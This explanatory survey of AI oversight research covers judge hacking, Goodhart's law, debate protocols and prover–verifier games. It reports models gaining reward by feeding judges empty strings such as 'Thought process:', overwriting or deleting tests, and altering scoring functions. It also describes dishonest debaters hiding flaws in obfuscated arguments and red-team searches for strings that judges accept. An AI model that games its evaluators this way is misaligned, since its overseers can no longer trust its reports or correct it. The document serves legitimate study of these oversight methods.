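# Using competing AI systems to oversee one another: debate, prover–verifier games and red-team models

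## How optimization exploits a judge, and how a rival might expose it

Developers train many AI systems by rating their answers and making highly rated answers more frequent. When a person or a second AI model does the rating, that rater is the judge. Its verdict is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the designers want. The verdict can differ from the truth, and this matters more as AI systems take on work that people cannot easily check. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system.

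Some proposals add a rival, a second AI system rewarded for exposing the first one's errors. Debate between AI systems, prover–verifier games, red-team models and generator–discriminator training all take this approach. Researchers disagree about how well it works. The rival may tell the judge something useful, or it may only be a second skilled persuader.

### Answers that satisfy the judge

Suppose a model in training writes solutions to math problems and gets a reward whenever another language model, the judge, accepts one. The designers want correct solutions, but if the model can produce a wrong solution that the judge accepts, training reinforces that too.

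*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model learned to exploit its judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer in its prompt and replied yes or no. The run collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept accepting them. In later tests, "Thought process:" fooled that judge and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct on roughly 60 to 90% of questions, and bare punctuation fooled GPT-4o on up to 35%.

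Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. When the errors are the judge's, the narrower term "judge hacking" fits. A judge makes a false positive error when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative error when it rejects a right one.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward signals and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. A model can easily learn to trigger a predictable error, such as one caused by a particular word, but not a random one. In experiments they summarize, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions at random, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards, although a different model collapsed at 30%. Egashira and colleagues instead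 built a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics with a judge's verdict as its only reward. They found that a measure they call exposure predicts which flaw in the judge the model will exploit first. The exposure of an empty pattern, such as a lone "{", is how often the model produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it and by the number of responses in a training step, which was 256. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time therefore earns about six undeserved rewards per step. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of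 those runs.

The untrained model almost never produced the patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Control runs without the planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which loophole training favors than of how often loopholes arise in practice. Some newer judges are also much harder to fool. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost nothing else on the list.

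Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem, so an accepted trick gets more weight where honest attempts mostly fail, about 2.6 times its weight on easy problems. Hard problems are also where a judge most needs help. High accuracy on a fixed test does not protect a judge from exploitation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that judges built from language models beat rule-based checkers in static tests but were easier to hack during training. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two related judges. On hard problems, the judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while the one with 93.3% was exploited in only one.

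Exploits can be more sophisticated than a stray bracket. In training runs reported in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent learned to pad its actions with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge until the developers added a style check.

### Four ways in which a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimizes it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

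- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score, so the winners are worse than they look.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes into unusual territory, where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** whoever is in charge intervenes on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so breaks the link that made it informative.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals causes the collapse.

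The adversarial variant comes in two forms. In the first, an agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and acts in advance to exploit it. The regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is everything else that raises the score. The agent only has to make its own goal coincide with high values of X, without changing G. For example, a grader tries to pick the best essays but favors long ones, and an advertiser who wants a product mentioned puts the mentions in long essays. The mentions may be rare across all essays, but they are common among the ones the grader picks because the grader favors length.

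In the second form, the regulator rewards the agent for raising the metric, which changes the agent's goal. The agent then raises the metric in a way the regulator never considered. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Training by reward resembles this second form because the designers themselves create the incentive to score well.

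A model that answers "{" hardly needs a plan or an aim of its own, and extremal Goodhart describes the case well enough, because the judge met an answer unlike anything it could assess. But Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the line between extremal and adversarial Goodhart is not clear-cut, since a search through a large and rich enough space will find strategies that work adversarially even if nobody put an adversary there. They expect the variants of Goodhart's law to appear roughly in order as optimization grows stronger, with the adversarial one last and hardest to anticipate.

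The mathematics of Goodhart's law mostly does not cover adversaries. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the effect of selecting for high scores depends heavily on how the score's errors are distributed. If the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has twice the variance of the error, then selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the goal, by about two thirds of the rise in the score. If the error can take extreme values and the goal cannot, the same selection can drive the goal towards its minimum. Their analysis, as they note, leaves out adversarial players, which search for errors rather than drawing them from a distribution.

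Early experiments also left out the adversarial case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can be optimized against a learned judge. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the human, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, along a curve smooth enough to predict. The researchers considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

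That caveat no longer holds. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists what models trained on coding tasks have since done to pass their tests: overwriting the tests, altering the scoring function while the program runs, deleting assertions, and ending the program early. Gupta and Joshi report that one model that could overwrite its evaluator came to do so in 99.9% of cases, while solving about 1% of the problems. It is debatable whether such a model has aims of its own, but it certainly manipulates the proxy, which is how Gao and colleagues defined adversarial Goodhart.

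### Four ways to add a rival

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system's reward is its chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge stays fixed, though a model trained to imitate the human's verdicts may stand in to save time. Competition does not eliminate reward hacking, which also appeared in debate training runs in 2026.

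In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the judge as well as the model it judges. They reward the judge, a weak but trusted verifier, for answering yes-or-no questions correctly, and a stronger, untrusted prover for getting the verifier to say yes whatever the truth. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. There, one model plays both a "helpful" role, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" role, rewarded for wrong and convincing ones.

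A red-team model earns reward for finding inputs or outputs on which another system fails. A fixed standard has to define what counts as a failure, and the developers then decide whether to repair the system. That system can be a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack by Li and colleagues that searched a judge's own likely outputs for strings it would accept, and raised the false-positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic strings produced lower rates, between 27.5% and 58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on others.

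In a generator–discriminator pair, the generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator acts as the judge, trying to tell them from real ones. The discriminator earns reward for being right and the generator for fooling it. Both learn throughout training.

### Advising the judge or retraining it

A rival can help in two ways. It can point out a flaw in the case at hand to a fixed judge, who still decides the case but does not improve between cases. Or it can supply failures that developers use to retrain the judge, so that the same trick stops working in later cases. Debate in its original form uses a fixed judge, while prover–verifier games and generator–discriminator training retrain it. Red-team models usually supply failures for retraining too, although a developer can also use one just to measure how serious the problem is.

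Advice doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand, but it is limited by the judge's own understanding. A judge that doesn't improve can fall behind the model it evaluates. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger.

Retraining can repair the judge itself, sometimes with little effort. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model responses down to their first sentences, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted empty openers or punctuation, including strings absent from their training data, though the larger judge still accepted a lone comma on about 5% of questions in one dataset.

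But training the judge this way requires correct labels. Anyone can see that a first sentence alone is not a solution, and Kirchner and colleagues could tell which sneaky solutions were wrong because their problems had known answers. In a field where nobody can check the answers, the judge can't learn from a subtle error until somebody recognizes it, and recognizing such errors was the original difficulty.

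One repair is also rarely enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a model had exploited first, the model moved on to another, and the delay was 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other. Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated retraining should gain if their curves hold. They write the true reward after training as

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β governs how fast the judge's errors eat the gains. Retraining the judge on fresh feedback at k evenly spaced points adds β·d·log k. That is worth having, but the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and it does nothing about the regressional losses, which sit in α. They derived this and did not test it, for models they thought incapable of fighting back.

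### Where a contest can settle

Arguments about these designs often depend on where training would end up, and they use terms from game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Debate is zero-sum because only one side can win the verdict. A prover–verifier game is not zero-sum, because both players can do well on a question whose true answer is yes.

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A verifier answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. The prover can either send a proof whenever one exists or send noise. The verifier can either say yes only to valid proofs or ignore the messages and toss a coin. The first number in each cell is the verifier's payoff, the share of questions it gets right, and the second is the prover's payoff, the share to which the verifier says yes.

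| | Prover sends proofs | Prover sends noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier checks proofs** | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| **Verifier tosses a coin** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The table has two equilibria. One is the top left cell, where the verifier is always right. The other is the bottom right cell, where the verifier would do no better than chance by checking noise, and the prover would gain nothing by sending proofs to a verifier that ignores them. Anil and colleagues identify the same problem in their own game, where a verifier that disregards the prover can be part of a stable outcome.

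A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Checking is dominant for this verifier and sending proofs is dominant for this prover, yet the bad equilibrium still exists. So a proof that honesty is a dominant strategy does not by itself show that training will produce honesty.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will choose its best reply. If the verifier leads, it commits to checking and the prover's best reply is to send proofs, which rules out the outcome in the bottom right cell. Anil and colleagues prove a general version of this, provided that the verifier commits before it sees the question. If the prover leads instead, it does best by revealing nothing, because their scoring gives the prover a severe penalty when the verifier is confident that the answer is no. Kirchner and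 colleagues also build on the version in which the verifier leads, but note that training real networks is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

### What a critic has to get right

Suppose now that a proposer offers answers and a critic earns reward when the judge rejects them. For the critic to stop a false answer, four things have to happen. It must find the flaw, report it, show it within the rules (a word limit, say, or a ban on outside sources) and win the judge's belief. Give these steps invented probabilities of 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, each on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded:

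0.8 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648.

If the judge relies on the critic alone, about 35% of false answers survive, although no single step looks weak. Even if the critic found every flaw, 19% would still survive. A more capable critic raises the first of the four numbers, while the second depends on the critic's incentives, the third on the format and the fourth on the judge.

The figure won't stay at 35% either if the proposer is still in training, because training reinforces the answers that survive. Lyu and colleagues' measure gives a rough idea of the effect. With this critic in place, a trick that earned six undeserved rewards per step would earn about two, which is close to the lowest exposure at which any pattern took over in their main runs (1.92).

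Critics can also do harm by persuading a judge to reject correct answers. If a judge accepts all of 1,000 answers, 800 of which are correct, it makes 200 mistakes. With a critic's help, it rejects about 130 of the false answers and accepts the other 70, but each correct answer it rejects because of a false critique is a new mistake. If this happens to 5% of the correct answers, the judge makes about 110 mistakes in total. At about 16%, the critic no longer helps, and above that the judge would do better without it. Rewarding a critic only for rejections gives it an incentive to raise that percentage.

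The judge may catch some errors unaided, so the critic's value depends on which additional errors it catches. Suppose the judge alone would catch 70% of false answers. If the critic's successes are independent of the judge's, about 11% of false answers get past both. If the critic finds only what the judge would have found anyway, 30% get past, the same as with no critic. Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges tend to err on the same answers.

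## The case that honesty wins when two AI systems argue before a judge

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie rests on a difference in workload. A debater who defends a false answer has to give reasons for it and then defend every step of that reasoning when questioned, while the opponent only has to show that one step is wrong.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply addresses the strongest remaining objection, so the judge follows one line of argument until a debater has no answer, and never sees a full comparison of beaches and temperatures. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses,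 because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

A debater can lose because of one flaw, even if its other points were good. Human competitive debate instead penalizes a side for leaving any argument unanswered. The AI debaters also choose their own sides and may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. If lying really is harder, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

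Irving and colleagues don't prove that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. They worry, among other things, that a judge will keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown a weaker one to be misleading.

### Shrinking a question to one fact

The mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

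Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a debater can hand it a solution to check, it reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a filled-in sudoku. Once a critic can reply, the judge's program H settles a question q by whether

there is a move x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these statements can express every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

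Counting primes shows how the debate reduces a huge question to a small one. Suppose the proposer claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, the proposer must give separate counts for the two halves of the disputed range, and the critic challenges one of those counts.

| Range in dispute | Count for lower half (true count) | Count for upper half (true count) | Critic challenges |
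|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 (4) | 3 (2) | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the number in dispute, and at the end it tests whether 15 is prime. The proposer could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but the counts for the two halves must add up to a false total, so at least one of them is always false. A dispute over 16 numbers takes four rounds, and one over 2^1000 numbers, far too many for anyone to go through, takes 1,000 rounds. If the proposer had said six and counted honestly, no challenge would have led to a false claim.

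The same method works for any long deterministic computation. The proposer states what the computer's memory contained at the midpoint, the critic picks the half with the error, and they repeat this on that half until only one step remains, which the judge checks.

A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true statement in PSPACE, and of a false one only with small probability. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this theorem does not make the second debater unnecessary. The theorem applies to computations with a precise mathematical definition. Human judgment is more like a black box (an "oracle" in complexity theory) that takes a question and returns an answer, and nobody can write out its code. Unlike the single-prover theorem, the debate theorem still holds when the computation consults such a box.

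### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from four or six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random, and then kept fixed. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move after simulating 10,000 continuations, so the players came close to perfect play without any training.

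| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, lie can change | Honest player wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar must name its false digit before the first move, and the honest player wins only if it beats all nine possible lies in separate games. In the column before it, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. With six pixels, letting rivals choose the evidence adds 15 percentage points, and making the liar commit to a digit adds another 14.5. With four pixels, that commitment accounts for more than two thirds of the total gain.

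When a lie succeeded, the liar had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let players reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player therefore could not show the judge the blank gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

The experiment supports the idea that an honest player can overcome selective evidence from an equally informed rival. The rules barred players from lying about the evidence itself, so the experiment didn't test that. Irving and colleagues also had people play an informal version in which a liar had to pass off a photograph of a cat as one of a dog, or the reverse. They found that lying was extremely difficult, but didn't run a formal experiment on this version.

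### How little the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem does not establish how much of the debate a judge must read, which matters because human attention is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict.

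Take a computation written as a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic then either accepts or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the gate's claimed output (one bit) and its two inputs (two bits). The total is

log₂(s) + 3.

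For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. If the circuit doubles in size, the judge reads one more bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem a polynomial-length debate can decide, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits under any protocol.

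These results assume all-powerful debaters who play perfectly and a judge who never misreads. If the critic names the wrong gate, the judge finds no error and accepts the lie. Misreading a bit in the gate's number can have the same effect, because it sends the judge to a different gate, which probably has no error. A judge that misreads 1% of bits reads all 23 bits correctly only about 79% of the time. Real judges, human or model, also make mistakes about what they have read correctly. The theorems cover only the verdict, so a debate can satisfy them and still give the judge a slanted picture of the evidence.

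### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, often on physics problems. The dishonest side found a series of tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, they introduced cross-examination to counter ambiguous statements. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust the statement's meaning to fit later arguments.

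A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Researchers found no fix for this problem.

A large number N that is the product of two primes gives a simple example. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that it isn't. The proposer still claims that N is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims separately that each range contains none. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false. If it could always tell which one, it could keep challenging smaller ranges until it found a factor of N, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. The prime-counting debate had the same structure, but its critic had unlimited computing power, so it always knew which half to challenge.

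An honest critic can still tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step checked turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing for primality. They saw no comparable way to tell flawed arguments from correct ones in the physics debates.

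They also describe how to construct such an argument without knowing where it fails. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then supports the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

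Honest arguments were fragile too. Two honest arguments about the physics problems had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can't be relied on for the whole of PSPACE. In the mathematical analogy, debate then covers only a much smaller class called MA, roughly the problems for which a debater could write out a complete proof that a judge could check in polynomial time. They think this leaves out a lot of expertise. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to prove it to a layperson step by step.

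### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to give up the recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has the proposer write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic reads the whole argument and identifies a step as wrong, and a human judges only that step. A dishonest proposer can then no longer hide the flaw in a part of the argument it hasn't written yet.

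For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs computing time of order T log T, not much more than it takes to work through the argument once. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to questions people disagree about. In their example, one AI system, the proposer, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the critic objects, raters vote on that study, and the proposer wins if the share that agrees is close enough to its estimate.

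This version needs a further condition, because small errors in many such estimates could add up to a large error in the conclusion. The constant K measures how far the conclusion's probability can move when the raters' probabilities move by a given amount, and the number of human judgments needed grows with K². That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol has to detect a discrepancy of 1 in 600, and its formula gives about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment (if the logarithm in it is natural). Even then, the honest side is only guaranteed a 60% chance of winning, so a judge would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result. These constants come from a proof, and a practical system might do much better.

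The larger burden is writing the argument. For a big piece of software, the proposer would have to document why every part works. The method also can't establish conclusions that have no argument of manageable length, and these include many of the expert judgments that Barnes and Christiano had in mind.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) brings back the recursion but requires less of the critic. The main theorem in the first version, posted in 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability, a condition explained below. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

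The proposer, or "prover", splits its claim into sub-claims. The critic, or "estimator", gives a probability that each one is true, and doesn't have to say which one is false. The proposer then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If the proposer got the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the critic's error. Each round compares the critic's new estimates with its earlier one, and the last round compares its estimates with human judgment.

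Suppose one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic is off by only one percentage point and the proposer's reward is tiny. If the proposer hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 in 10,000. A proposer therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate.

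But a dishonest critic can use the same estimates against a true argument. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. The critic says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each estimate is again off by only one percentage point, so an honest proposer would find no large error to attack, yet together the estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

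Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. When a conclusion needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. When it depends on a comfortable majority of them, ρ can be as low as 4.

False arguments lose on average, stable or not, so stability helps only honest proposers. A proposer who knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it also loses. In effect, the protocol rejects more correct answers in order to avoid accepting wrong ones.

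Another weakness is the amount of computation the critic needs, which includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good enough critic exists. It constructs the critic using the true answers, which nobody would have for a question that needed a debate, so training would have to find such a critic some other way.

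### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer says which of its sub-claims are true, and the critic picks one at random to pursue.

The main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer lists 66 of them, two thirds, as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 listings are false. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, even without knowing which are false. Sixteen independent picks would catch the lie about 99% of the time.

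Now suppose the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single false statement would overturn that majority, and checking one of the 50 papers at random would find it only 1 time in 50. To be sure of finding it, the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol instead lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the proposer then loses at once.

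The number ρ extends this idea to other ways of combining evidence. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. If errors do overturn the conclusion, a critic that picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 4. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all n of its sub-claims, ρ is n. ρ also measures stability in the prover–estimator protocol.

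Most debates have several levels, because the sub-claim that the critic picks may need an argument of its own. With d levels, a single run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so catching it reliably takes on the order of ρ^d runs. Suppose each claim rests on 99 others, and there are three levels with ρ = 4. Then ρ^d is 64, and about 300 runs give a 99% chance of catching the false answer. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 claims.

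Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. This holds even if the judge has an honest critic and can see the whole argument. If the judge and critic can check only m of the bottom-level claims, some set of errors would overturn the conclusion, and they would have at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing them. To be right 99% of the time, they need at least 0.98 × ρ^d checks. The bound applies when every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two branches end in the same question.

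This narrows where further progress could come from. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might exploit the proposer's limited computing power, or assume something about how human judgment works instead of treating it as a black box.

### Why a dominant strategy is the stronger guarantee

The prover–estimator protocol has a Stackelberg guarantee, in which the proposer moves first. Some critic strategy can defeat any fixed dishonest strategy, but different dishonest strategies may require different critics. The proposer keeps changing during training, so a critic that beat an earlier version may lose to the current one.

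In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. The critic's rule for choosing sub-claims works against every proposer, and an honest proposer with a stable argument beats every critic. Neither side has to predict what the other will do, which Li and colleagues expect to make training much more stable.

Their guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the prover–estimator guarantee holds on average, so its debaters may still answer a small share of questions wrongly. That could be a serious weakness if those included the highest-stakes questions.

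A dominant strategy can still be hard to learn. When ρ^d is 64, a proposer that lies may win up to 63 of every 64 runs, so training would have to sample many debates before the penalty for lying became detectable.

### Questions without a stable argument

Stability suits questions that people settle by accumulating evidence, such as whether a drug works. It fits poorly where one error can ruin the conclusion, most clearly in mathematical proofs, which usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check proofs, and debate only the rest.

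Legal documents are harder because they have this fragility and also require human judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention contracts and laws in which a misplaced comma cost millions of dollars. Whether a long contract is sound depends on all its passages at once, and no computer can check that the way it checks a proof.

Software falls in between. As the prover–estimator paper points out, overlapping tests can make the case for a program depend less on any single test. But the claim that a program contains no hidden backdoor has the same form as the claim that N has no factor in any range, and passing many tests is weak evidence against a flaw that somebody designed to escape them. Close calls are also a problem. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an honest proposer can't make the margin any wider than the evidence does.

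Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most relevant claims are either precise enough for formal proof or robust enough for debate. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

When an argument is robust, a rival is also less clearly necessary. In the example with the papers, the critic only picks one at random, which a judge could do alone. Chen and colleagues develop this idea for a single prover. They assume that the result of a computation stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. The judge then needs to check only on the order of 1/ε answers, at least in their protocols against provers with limited computing power. This approach doesn't require two equally able debaters, or an honest one.

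Li and colleagues reply that this condition is more restrictive than theirs and requires everyone to fix the whole computation in advance, while debaters can build their arguments as they go. Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That helps with random mistakes, but not with a conclusion that depends on every step. If each of 1,000 steps gets five opinions, changing three of the 5,000 answers, all for the same step, is still enough to overturn the result.

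A skilled critic might do much better than random sampling by recognizing flaws. But the theorems for debaters with limited computing power don't assume this ability when the argument is too long to write out.

### Whether training would find the honest strategy

All these theorems concern the strategies available to the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the debaters could learn them. Existing theory mostly assumes the judge is known, but in training the debaters have to work out what persuades the judge from its verdicts, one debate at a time, and they never see the true answers.

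Lechner and colleagues also think an advanced AI system's advantage would more likely be knowledge about the world that people haven't learned than superior computing power. Protein structure is very hard to compute in general, for instance, but AlphaFold predicts it well, probably because it has learned regularities in natural proteins. If they are right, a theory about debaters with vast computing power leaves out much of the knowledge that debate would have to bring out.

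Researchers have constructed problems on which two opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that let them learn as much as possible about the judge from the verdict, whereas opposed debaters choose arguments to win. Cooperation may still be unsafe in practice, since two cooperating systems could also agree on a lie. Irving and colleagues made their game zero-sum to prevent that, but the incentive that keeps debaters honest can also slow down their learning.

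Irving and colleagues had raised the related concern that two debaters might both learn to be honest during training and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. In ordinary online learning, where a system makes predictions and then sees the right answers, k wrong labels cause little more than k extra mistakes over a long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be far more sensitive to errors by the judge. For any constant d above 1, they find problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and d were 20, a judge who was wrong in 2% of debates would leave the debaters wrong in 40%. A judge's error rate is therefore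 not a safe estimate of the error rate of the models it trains, although these are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and the effect may be smaller on ordinary questions.

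## Prover–verifier games: training a checker against a prover that tries to fool it

The theorems about debate treat the judge as fixed, whereas prover–verifier games rest on the idea that a checker becomes trustworthy by learning from solutions written to deceive it. Each round of retraining teaches the checker to reject some of the prover's tricks. If no tricks remain, the prover can convince the checker only with a correct solution that is clearly explained.

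### Why it matters who moves first

Anil and colleagues want a verifier that some prover can convince whenever the true answer is yes, and that no prover can convince when the true answer is no.

Only some orders of play lead to such a verifier. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders, which differ in which player commits to a strategy first (a neural network's strategy is its full set of weights) and in when the players see the question.

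| Order of play | Number of orders | Where the game can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy | 4 | Verifier gives a fixed answer and ignores the prover |
| Prover first, then verifier, then question | 1 | Prover's messages carry no information |
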